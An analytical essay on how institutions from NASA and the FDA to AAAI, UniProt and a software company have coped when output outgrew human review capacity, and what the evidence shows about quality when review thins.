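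In 1938 two Langley researchers, Eastman Jacobs and Arthur Kantrowitz, tried to build a nuclear fusion reactor. Jacobs had obtained $5,000 from Lewis, the director, by describing the project as a study of atomic power for aircraft. Lewis saw the apparatus on a visit, realised what it was and immediately cancelled the project. Langley then had 426 employees, few enough for him to discover such a project by walking around, which would have been much less likely in 1945.

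### Apollo

When an agency contracts out its research, other organisations do most of the producing, but the agency remains responsible for reviewing it. Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development worked mainly in this way during the Second World War, and NASA did so on a much larger scale in the Apollo programme. Between 1960 and 1965, NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 to about 34,000, while the number of people working for its contractors grew from about 36,500 to about 377,000. The number of contractor employees per NASA employee rose from between three and four to about eleven at the peak.

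These headcounts don't give a review-to-production ratio either, because many of NASA's employees did research, ran tests or launched rockets, and the contractors had their own inspectors. NASA's engineers set the requirements, held formal design reviews and decided on major changes. They left most of the detailed design and routine inspection to the contractors, with government inspectors stationed in the factories. The headcounts don't show how much of the contractors' work NASA staff examined.

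On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. The investigating board found deficiencies in the spacecraft's design, workmanship and quality control, and found that NASA had lacked an accurate picture of its condition. When the contractor delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding, and the contractor's list of unfinished work was incomplete. Engineers ordered another 623 changes after delivery, so reviewers had to use outdated records to assess a spacecraft that was still changing.

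The board's most serious criticisms concerned a danger in plain view. The crew were sealed in a cabin with pure oxygen and material that could burn, yet nobody had classified the test as hazardous. NASA had used pure oxygen in its Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire, and its engineers had come to accept the risk. More inspectors might have found more of the bad workmanship, but if they too had accepted the risk, they would have been much less likely to question the oxygen.

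## What did institutions do when output outgrew their reviewers?

The NACA and NASA mostly stretched their existing review systems. Other institutions changed theirs when reviewers fell behind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired more reviewers, and a large AI conference had its authors review submissions. Wartime arms inspectors began to examine only samples, and a protein database published unreviewed entries alongside its reviewed ones.

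### Hiring: the FDA after 1992

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has examined the evidence that it is safe and effective. By the early 1990s the agency had too few people to do this promptly. The FDA's 2005 white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* describes reviews then as slow and unpredictable, and says the agency couldn't afford computers for all its reviewers. American patients waited longer than patients elsewhere for new AIDS drugs. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines.

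The FDA had the equivalent of 1,277 full-time staff working on reviews of new drugs and biologics, such as gene therapies, in 1992 and 2,346 in 2000, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. The increase was 84%, or about 8% a year. Growth then slowed, and the FDA had 2,503 such staff in 2004. These totals seem to include support staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* says the FDA hired nearly 600 new reviewers to meet the goals of the first fee programme, which ran for five years.

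Most of the gain in speed came early. The median standard drug took 27 months to approve in 1993, 18 in 1995 and 13 in 1998, but 14 in 2001. For priority drugs, which the FDA expects to be a significant advance on existing treatments, the median fell from 21 months to 5 within two years and then settled at about 6. The FDA's own figures, which combine drugs with biologics, show smaller falls. Between 1997 and 2001 the FDA's annual spending of fee money on reviews rose from $84 million to $161 million, but median approval times for both standard and priority drugs barely improved.

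One reason is that the reviewers had taken on new work. When Congress renewed the fees in 1997, the FDA agreed to shorter deadlines and to more consultation with companies during drug development. The consultation was closer to supervision than to refereeing. In the 2001 fiscal year the staff scheduled 1,361 meetings with companies. A typical meeting involved 17 reviewers from six disciplines, and reviewers estimated that a comprehensive one took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, most of it in preparation. The upper estimate is about a third of one reviewer's working year, assuming 200 eight-hour days.

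The FDA's hiring also made up for an old shortage of reviewers rather than keeping pace with a surge in applications. The agency approved 193 drugs with new active ingredients from 1985 to 1992 and 259 from 1993 to 2000, an increase of 34%. Its review staff grew much faster, so the review-to-production ratio probably rose. If applications had doubled every year or two, the same hiring would have left the agency further behind than before.

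Some of the money for this came from the agency's other programmes. The FDA had the equivalent of 9,013 full-time staff in total in 1992 and 8,917 in 2000, while the staff for everything except drug and biologic review fell from 7,736 to 6,571. Managers moved the money because the agency had to maintain its own spending on drug review to keep collecting fees, and for years Congress did not fund pay rises for FDA staff. The FDA inspected makers of medical devices less often and did not routinely inspect those whose products carried lower risks.

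The FDA found it nearly as hard to keep reviewers as to find them, because drug companies wanted people who knew how the agency worked and paid them more. Between 1998 and 2000, about 10% of its medical officers left each year, roughly double the rate at two other federal health agencies, as did 14% of its mathematical statisticians. The staff grew by an average of 134 people a year from 1992 to 2000. If 10% of an average staff of about 1,800 left each year, the agency would have had to hire more than 300 people a year to grow that much, and most of them would have been replacements.

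GAO gives no figure for how long a recruit took to become a competent reviewer, but the FDA's bonus rules offer a clue. The agency offered retention bonuses of up to 10% of salary in the specialities it was losing, and limited them to people with at least two years' experience of drug review. The recruits were also scientists and doctors who had already trained for years, so producing a reviewer took much longer than two years in total.

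Experienced staff had to mentor the newcomers, but the deadlines left them less time to do so. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training, professional development and mentoring. In 2000 and 2001, reviewers at its centre for biologics spent only about 12 days, while those at its drug centre spent 19.

### Widening the pool: AAAI-26 and the journals

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest annual conferences in its field. It received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of AAAI-26, held in January 2026. After it removed those that broke its rules, about 23,000 remained, nearly twice as many as it had reviewed the year before. It expanded its programme committee of volunteer reviewers to more than 28,000 members, nearly three times the previous number.

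These figures imply that the 2025 conference had roughly 0.8 committee members per reviewed paper and the 2026 conference about 1.2. By headcount, the review-to-production ratio rose by half in a year when output doubled. Measured in reviewer hours, it probably changed much less. If each paper got about as many reviews as before, the number of reviews doubled while the committee roughly tripled, so the average member wrote about a third fewer reviews.

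AAAI looked for the extra reviewers among its own authors, expecting everyone who submitted a paper to join the reviewer pool unless something serious prevented it. The organisers then vetted them by research experience and could appoint the more experienced ones as senior members. More than 75,000 people were listed as authors on submissions, and the committee was a little over a third that size.

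Many of AAAI's 18,000 additional reviewers were probably early in their careers, since the conference is unlikely to have found that many among senior professors. Verma (2026) says in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing across academia, nearly always unpaid.

The expansion was very quick. Abstracts were due on 25 July 2025 and papers on 1 August. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, the first round of reviewing ran from 12 August to 1 September.

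*Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how software matched 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers for that round in less than half an hour. Each paper got one senior reviewer and three ordinary ones, or about 3.6 assignments per reviewer. One of the three was a "reciprocal" reviewer, presumably an author who reviews in return for submitting.

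Programme chairs Jenkins and Taylor (2026) report in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* that every paper received at least two human reviews, and that those promoted to a second round received at least three. The organisers had assigned more reviewers than that, apparently to allow for some who would not deliver. The conference also gave each paper a machine-written review as an experiment.

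Reviewers could say which papers they wanted to read. About 16,000 did, and more than half of them received only papers they had asked for. The remaining 8,800 or so reviewers, over a third of the pool, had not asked for any. The software matched these reviewers to papers by comparing the text of each submission with their own earlier publications, which probably works less well for people who have published little.

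Authors who review one another also have a conflict of interest, because two of them can ask for each other's papers and agree to be generous. Cui and colleagues calculated that the previous year's matching method would have given 950 such pairs each other's papers in the first round, while their new method gave none. The new method also cut the number of cases in which past co-authors reviewed the same paper from 1,028 to 158. This makes correlated errors less likely, since people who have worked together often think alike. However, the reviewers' expertise and preferences fitted the papers about 3% less well.

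The organisers had more trouble with administration than with finding reviewers. Jenkins and Taylor say that with around 70,000 authors, the organisers received some questions thousands of times, and keeping up with email became one of the hardest parts of the job. Volunteers had to build new software during the process because existing tools could not handle the volume. The chairs concluded that a conference of this size needs permanent staff and can no longer rely on researchers' spare time.

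Journals have found it much harder to widen their pool of reviewers. Achim cites industry data from a major submission system, in which the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. An editor who wants two reviewers must now ask about nine people, up from about five in 2018. The extra invitations roughly offset the lower acceptance rate, so the total supply of reviewers probably did not fall.

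The decline began long before AI could write papers. At six journals in ecology and evolution, 56% of invitations led to a completed review in 2003 and 37% in 2015. One explanation for the difference between journals and AAAI is that a conference can ask people to review when they want something from it, while a journal often writes to someone who has no paper under consideration there. The conference's request is also easier to plan around because it covers a few papers over three weeks known in advance.

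### Sampling: military procurement in the Second World War

After the United States entered World War II in December 1941, its factories were soon producing far more than inspectors could examine item by item. The armed services turned increasingly to acceptance sampling, in which an inspector judges a whole batch from a random sample. Bullets had to be sampled anyway, because firing one uses it up, but inspectors could in principle have checked every item of most other supplies. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s and 1930s to check telephone equipment. In 1942, engineers from Bell helped the Army's Ordnance Department draw up tables for its own inspectors.

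A sampling plan has three parts. The batch is a group of items made in the same way, such as 1,000 fuses from one production run. The sample is the items the inspector picks at random and examines, such as 80 of the fuses. The acceptance number is the largest number of defective items the inspector will tolerate in the sample. If it is two, the inspector accepts all 1,000 fuses after finding two or fewer bad ones, and rejects them all after finding three.

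The chance that a bad batch will slip through depends on how bad it is. Suppose a batch of N items contains D defective ones, and the inspector takes a sample of n. The chance of finding exactly k defective items is:

C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) ÷ C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding the results for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives the chance that the inspector accepts the batch. The last column of the table shows the average amount of inspection if the inspector then checks every item in each rejected batch.

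| Defective fuses in a batch of 1,000 | Chance of acceptance | Average number of fuses inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 116 |
| 20 | 79% | 274 |
| 50 | 22% | 799 |
| 100 | 1% | 992 |

This plan saves almost nine-tenths of the work when batches are good but very little when they are bad, because the inspector rejects most bad batches and then has to check the remaining fuses. The services could also send a rejected batch back to the manufacturer to sort, so the manufacturer bore the cost of bad work and had a reason to improve.

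Sampling works unusually well as output grows, because the protection depends mainly on the size of the sample, not on its share of the batch. If the batch contains 10,000 fuses and 5% are defective, a sample of 80 still gives only a 23% chance of acceptance, almost the same as for the smaller batch. Output has risen tenfold, but the inspector does no more work unless the batch fails.

In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician in a wartime research group at Columbia University, developed a method called sequential sampling that reduced the work further. The inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch. On average this takes about half as many items as a fixed sample with the same protection against wrong decisions.

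The armed services could adopt sampling within a year or two because Bell had already spent more than a decade developing it. Wartime courses in statistical quality control lasted little more than a week, since an inspector could follow the tables without understanding the mathematics behind them.

The services gave up assurance about individual items. An inspector using this plan will accept 96% of the batches that contain ten bad fuses, and most of those bad fuses will reach the troops. The method also works only if the items in a batch are alike enough for the sample to represent the rest, and if the inspector can quickly tell whether an item is defective. Fuses from one production run meet these conditions much better than research reports do, partly because finding eighty reports on different subjects to be sound gives little indication of whether the next one is right.

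### Splitting the record: Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL

Swiss-Prot, a protein database that expert curators annotate by hand, began in 1986 with about 3,900 entries. According to *Benchmarks for measurement of duplicate detection methods in nucleotide databases*, the curator of each entry merges duplicate records, documents discrepancies between versions of the sequence, checks software predictions about the protein, reads the relevant papers in full, compares related proteins, and records the source of each statement. The entry then goes through another check before it is added to the database.

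Swiss-Prot's curators could not keep up with automated sequencing. *UniProtKB amid the turmoil of plant proteomics research* (Schneider and Poux, 2012) reports that the database had grown to about 83,000 proteins some ten years after it began, but most newly identified proteins were not readily available in it. In 1996 its maintainers therefore launched TrEMBL, a supplement of entries that software annotates and curators have not yet reviewed. Once a curator has reviewed an entry, it moves to Swiss-Prot. The two are now the reviewed and unreviewed parts of one database, run by an international consortium called UniProt.

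Before the split, every published entry had been through a curator, and the backlog was invisible to users. Afterwards they could see and use the backlog, with a label to warn them. Its size relative to the reviewed part has changed a great deal:

| Date | Reviewed entries (Swiss-Prot) | Unreviewed entries (TrEMBL) | Unreviewed per reviewed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before TrEMBL (1996) | all | none | 0 |
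| 2012 | 538,010 | 26,079,526 | 48 |
| 2014 | about half a million | about 80 million | about 150 |
| January 2024 | 570,420 | 251,131,639 | 440 |
| January 2026 | 574,627 | 202,556,314 | 353 |

The 2012 figures come from Schneider and Poux, the 2014 figures from *UniProt* (a paper describing the database), and the 2024 figures from *Multi-Modal CLIP-Informed Protein Editing*, whose researchers had downloaded both parts. The last row comes from UniProt's release notes (2026).

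The ratio has fallen since 2024 because the consortium began removing unreviewed entries, not because it reviewed more. Swiss-Prot gained only about 4,200 entries in those two years. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) explains that laboratories were submitting genomes so fast that some species had become over-represented. The new policy keeps the proteins of one or a few representative genomes per species, along with every reviewed entry and any unreviewed entries with especially useful evidence, such as a known three-dimensional structure. The consortium expected to cover 34% more species with up to 43% fewer proteins.

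*UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) reports that about 126 million entries left the database during 2025 and that, as of January 2026, the consortium had marked another 59 million for removal. That would leave about 141 million, or roughly 245 unreviewed entries for each reviewed one. The removed sequences remain in an archive, but ordinary searches no longer find them. The consortium was keeping 62.5% of the entries from animals, plants and other eukaryotes, but only 22.6% of those from archaea, a group of single-celled organisms that biologists know much less about.

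The reviewed part of UniProt now grows very slowly. The latest release, from November, has 576,073 reviewed entries, 332 more than the previous one (UniProt, 2026). Since 2012, the net gain has averaged about 2,700 entries a year. At that rate, curators would need 75,000 years to review the entries that were unreviewed in January 2026.

Curators aren't expected to review every entry, and the count of reviewed entries understates their work, because they often merge several unreviewed entries into one and also keep old entries up to date. They also choose what to review. Human proteins account for 20,429 of the reviewed entries, about one for each human gene that codes for a protein. For plants, Schneider and Poux say that curators checked the predicted genes of only two species, rice and the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis*. More than 99% of the database is unreviewed, but a user who studies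 human proteins may hardly notice, while one who studies an obscure microbe may find only unreviewed entries.

Splitting the record took few resources, was fairly quick, and has lasted thirty years, but people and programs use the unreviewed part anyway. *Identification and correction of abnormal, incomplete and mispredicted proteins in public databases* (2008) describes a program that looks for signs of error in protein sequences. It flagged very few Swiss-Prot entries, but 58% of one group of human TrEMBL entries. Nobody had established how many of those were false alarms. Other software also uses TrEMBL entries to predict genes, so a mistake in one can spread to data that carry no warning label.

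### How fast can expert review grow?

AAAI expanded expert review faster than any of the other organisations, including Maskelyne's network of computers. AAAI's committee nearly tripled in a year, while the FDA's review staff took twelve years to nearly double. Langley's professional staff grew on a similar scale during the war, but over almost four years.

AAAI managed this because universities and companies had already taught its authors how to do research. The conference only had to persuade each of them to write a few unpaid reviews over three weeks. The FDA needed people who would do the work full time for years, so it had to compete with drug companies for them. It could do so only because the law gave it new funding from companies that could not sell their products without its approval.

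The AAAI method also relies on the number of authors growing with the number of papers. In 2026 there were about 2.6 authors for every paper submitted, so a rise in submissions brought more potential reviewers. If the same authors had each written twice as many papers, the conference would have had twice as much reviewing and nobody new to ask. AAAI limits each author to ten submissions, which restrains this but still leaves room for a large increase.

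AAAI could hardly triple its committee again, even with more authors to recruit from. It would need about 84,000 reviewers, more than the number of people who submitted a paper in 2026, including those without enough experience to review.

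## What is lost when each piece of work gets less review?

When an organisation can't find enough reviewers, each piece of work gets less review time. Few organisations know how much they lose as a result, because missed errors may not be discovered for years, if at all. Some of the best evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners a set number of hours for each application and reduces that number when it promotes them.

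### Patent examiners

A patent examiner decides, among other things, whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason to reject it has to grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, including searching for earlier inventions and corresponding with the applicant.

The hours a patent examiner gets to review an application depend on the technical field and the examiner's grade on the government pay scale. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used promotions between these grades to estimate the effects of shorter review times. They had data on 1.4 million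 applications and about 9,000 examiners.

Senior examiners might be more lenient for other reasons, so the researchers compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within each technical group, so it is unlikely that promoted examiners were getting better applications. The last column of the table also adjusts for the examiner's years of experience.

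| Grade | Time allowed, compared with GS-7 | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 100% | – | – |
| GS-9 | 88% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 78% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 70% | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 61% | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 56% | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, can sign all decisions alone | 52% | 19.0 | 10.8 |

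The patent office granted 68% of all the applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the rate would have been about 14 percentage points lower if every examiner had had as much time as those at GS-7.

Promoted examiners seem to have cut back on the slowest part of the job. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to find several earlier documents and explain why a competent engineer would have combined them. These rejections fell the most after promotions. Rejections of inventions as useless, or as something no one can patent, did not fall. Examiners also adapted somewhat. Those who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than in their first years at that grade.

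The main weakness of the study is that a promotion changes more than the time examiners are allowed. At the last two steps in the table, examiners also gain the right to sign decisions without a colleague's approval, so the extra grants there may partly reflect the loss of a second reviewer. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal supervision rules, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks.

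Frakes and Wasserman couldn't show directly that the extra patents were invalid. Owners were less likely to renew patents granted by higher-grade examiners, which suggests those patents were worth less. Citations by later patents are weaker evidence, since they rose after the first promotions and then fell back.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that after the FDA accepted review deadlines in exchange for fees, its approvals bunched just before those deadlines. Priority drugs had a six-month deadline. Among those still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped by more than 90%.

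The researchers then looked at what happened to 337 new drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

An earlier study by Carpenter led to a dispute with the FDA, which found mistakes in his data. He corrected them and said the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that, after the revision, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The revised percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few can change the result considerably.

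In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study after cleaning its data and adding other possible explanations. They found the link neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, but their objection is plausible because there were so few safety problems to analyse.

Even if the link is real, it doesn't show the effect of a shorter review, because a drug approved in the tenth month has been under review longer than one approved in the seventh. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an approaching deadline instead rushes the agency through the final stage, when it settles label warnings and plans for managing risks. Drugs still under review near the deadline may also be harder cases, although the comparison group included some that took even longer.

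Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found similar bunching where no formal deadline could explain it. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than double the share in an average month. They also approved more drugs at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more adverse effects, including deaths, and the problem was worse in especially busy Decembers.

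This is closer to evidence about reviewer load, because the same offices seem to have made worse decisions when they had more to make. The pattern remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and whether the drug had priority status, but the drugs may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They estimated the resulting deaths at between 1,400 and 9,000 a year. This rough estimate doesn't count the patients who benefited from the drugs.

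### Errors planted in manuscripts

Even a full-length review misses most errors. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports affected how many they caught.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, analysed a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, another medical journal. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

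*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* reports that the reviewers took an average of 109 minutes per review without training and 117 minutes with it, close to the two hours that Arbuzov and colleagues allowed for a full conference review. If conference reviewers are no better at finding errors than the *BMJ*'s, a conference should expect each reviewer to miss about two-thirds of the major errors, even if every reviewer spends two hours on each paper.

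Reviewers also miss errors that affect a paper's main claim. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites a study in which 68% of reviewers of a fictitious manuscript didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

These trials probably understate what reviewers notice, because someone who has found two fatal flaws may see little point in listing the other seven. Reviewers also chose how long to spend, so the trials can't show how many errors a reviewer would have found in half an hour.

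The results do give a rough idea of what each extra reviewer is worth. If every reviewer has a one-in-three chance of catching any given error, and they work independently, the share that n reviewers catch between them is:

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

One reviewer would catch an average of 3 of 9 errors, two would catch 5, and four would catch about 7.2. Cutting reviewers from four to two therefore means missing about two more errors, while cutting from two to none means missing five more. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to see, so the third and fourth reviewers catch fewer additional errors than this.

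### Reading speed in software inspection

Software companies have studied the speed of review more directly. In *Design and Code Inspections* (1976), Fagan described a method he had developed at IBM, in which the members of a small team prepare individually and then go through a design or program together in detail. In later testing, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code reviewed in a "walk-through", a less formal group reading.

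Fagan also calculated whether inspections saved more time than they took. For every thousand lines of code, inspecting the design saved a net 94 hours of programmers' time, and inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had begun testing, took 20 hours more than it saved. However, Fagan was evaluating his own method on a small sample, and his comparison can't separate the effect of slower reading from that of better organisation.

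Later researchers studied how fast reviewers should inspect code. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used data from several hundred inspections to relate the effort spent per thousand lines to how effective the inspection was. Its model provided guidelines for preparation time and the number of lines to cover per hour. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* examined 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where faster teams found fewer defects for the amount of material they covered.

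Neither dataset came from an experiment, and part of the relation between review speed and defects may arise because defects slow the review. A team goes through bad code more slowly because there is more to discuss.

In the mid-1990s Porter and colleagues ran a randomised experiment during the development of a compiler. They assigned one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. These changes had no significant effect on the rate at which reviewers found defects. The experiment had only 11 reviewers, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but it suggests that an organisation can sometimes cut the number of reviewers per item without losing much. It did not test what happens when each reviewer has to read faster.

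### Did growth make NeurIPS less consistent?

If less review leads to worse decisions, decisions at the big AI conferences would probably have become more arbitrary as the conferences grew. The organisers of NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two separate committees judge about a tenth of the submissions. Between the two experiments, total submissions grew more than fivefold, to over 9,000. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

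In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23.0%. Two committees that each accepted a random 22.7% of papers, the average rate in the 2021 experiment, would disagree about 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. Neither rate is clear evidence that consistency changed, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change.

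Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, examined whether the consistency of decisions changed at ICLR, another large AI conference, as submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025. Few conferences have repeated the NeurIPS experiment, so Huang used public review scores to estimate how often a second committee would have reached a different decision. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming the usual four reviewers per paper, it underestimated the rate of disagreement, giving 21.9% instead of 26.6%.

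The NeurIPS experiments are good evidence that a review system can handle a fivefold increase in submissions without becoming noticeably less consistent. But NeurIPS recruited more reviewers as it grew. In 2021 it had more than 8,000, and a typical paper got four reviews. The experiments therefore don't show what would have happened if the number of reviewers had stayed the same.

Two committees could also agree and both be wrong, if their errors are correlated. Or they could disagree about a sound paper because one found it more interesting, which was probably the case for most of the disagreement at NeurIPS. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for that reason.

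The two committees agreed much less when they had to spot an unusual problem. One flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three were on both lists. When choosing the best papers for special presentation, they picked 51 between them and agreed on only three. A conference that responded to a surge in submissions by accepting a much smaller share would probably make more arbitrary decisions.

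### Does quality fall smoothly or suddenly?

The patent data suggest a smooth decline that gets steeper as examiners have less time. The first two promotions cut an examiner's time by 22% and raised the grant rate by 1.6 points after adjusting for experience. The last two cut that time by another 9% of the original allowance but raised the rate by 5.8 points. Lighter supervision at the higher grades may explain some of this acceleration. But the planted-error arithmetic gives a similar shape, because the first reviewers an organisation removes are the ones who add least. In Huang's simulations, having only two reviewers per paper raised disagreement moderately, to between 23% and 30%.

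There may still be thresholds for particular kinds of error. A reviewer has to understand the work before finding a deep flaw in it. If that takes an hour, cutting a review from four hours to three may do little harm, but cutting it to 50 minutes could remove almost any chance of finding the flaw. The reviewer might still easily catch a spelling mistake or a missing citation. The total number of errors found could then fall smoothly even though reviewers had stopped finding the most important kind. The drop in obviousness rejections fits this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

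The patent study also covers only cuts of up to about half. In the earlier example of a group whose output rose tenfold, each reader's time fell by 85%. Extending the patent results that far would be guesswork.

The direction of these results probably applies to research better than their size does. Patent examiners, like referees, are specialists who search earlier work and judge whether something is new, but examiners do this full time and apply legal tests. The drug studies concern a decision with a clear outcome that others can check later, and many research claims have no such outcome.

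Which mistakes become more common also depends on what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. A patent examiner has to approve an application unless they find a reason to reject it, so shorter reviews lead to more bad patents. A research group that releases every report unless a reviewer objects would have the same problem. A group that requires a reviewer to vouch for each result might instead hold back more good work, unless its reviewers began vouching for results they hadn't properly checked.

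## How far has AI output already outrun human review?

Most of the evidence comes from software, where hosting services record who proposed each change, who approved it and whether anyone commented. Researchers can use these records to measure what share of changes were reviewed and, more roughly, how thoroughly. Few research groups keep similar records of their experiments and papers.

GitHub, the main code-hosting service, handled about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was handling 275 million a week, a pace of 14 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But many commits come from people who work alone and never had a reviewer, so records from teams that normally review each other's work are more useful.

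### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues obtained such records from a medium-sized company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, so conditions there were unusually favourable for AI to raise output. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

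The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The number of developers also grew, so the total rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

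The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
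|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers did more work, including about two-thirds more commented reviews. To comment on the same share of pull requests as before, they would have needed to write 121 commented reviews instead of 65. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each review had more code to cover.

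Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review within months of the order to double output. If AI reviews count, at least 84% of pull requests were being reviewed by the end, and coverage may not have fallen at all. The company probably used AI review more than most others. GitHub reports that an AI agent takes part in just over one in five reviews on its platform, according to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*.

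Reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. The AI-written pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. This suggests that coverage fell because there was too much code to review, not because engineers thought AI-written code needed less scrutiny.

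This company responded to its review shortfall in all three ways described earlier for the hypothetical research group, with some backlog, some shallower review and some unreviewed release. Before the increase, one in ten of the merged pull requests that received a commented human review took longer than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell. The company sent fewer changes through careful review and, late in the study, began approving some automatically, but it did not make careful review any faster.

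### Why stable revert rates are only partly reassuring

The share of pull requests that were reverted, meaning undone by a later pull request, fell slightly, which suggests that lighter review did not let through a flood of bad code. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the following week, these developers opened more bug fixes than the developers of other changes, but they also opened more new features by almost the same margin, so they were probably just busier.

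These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against a slow decline, because engineers revert a change only after someone notices it is broken. A flaw that appears only under unusual conditions may go unnoticed for years, and code that works but is hard to modify may never cause a revert. As with the patent examiners and referees, lighter review may mainly let through the mistakes that take longest to find.

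AI may also have made engineers more likely to fix a faulty change than to undo it, because a fix can now be written in a few minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects, which would be a benefit, or new ones in AI-written code.

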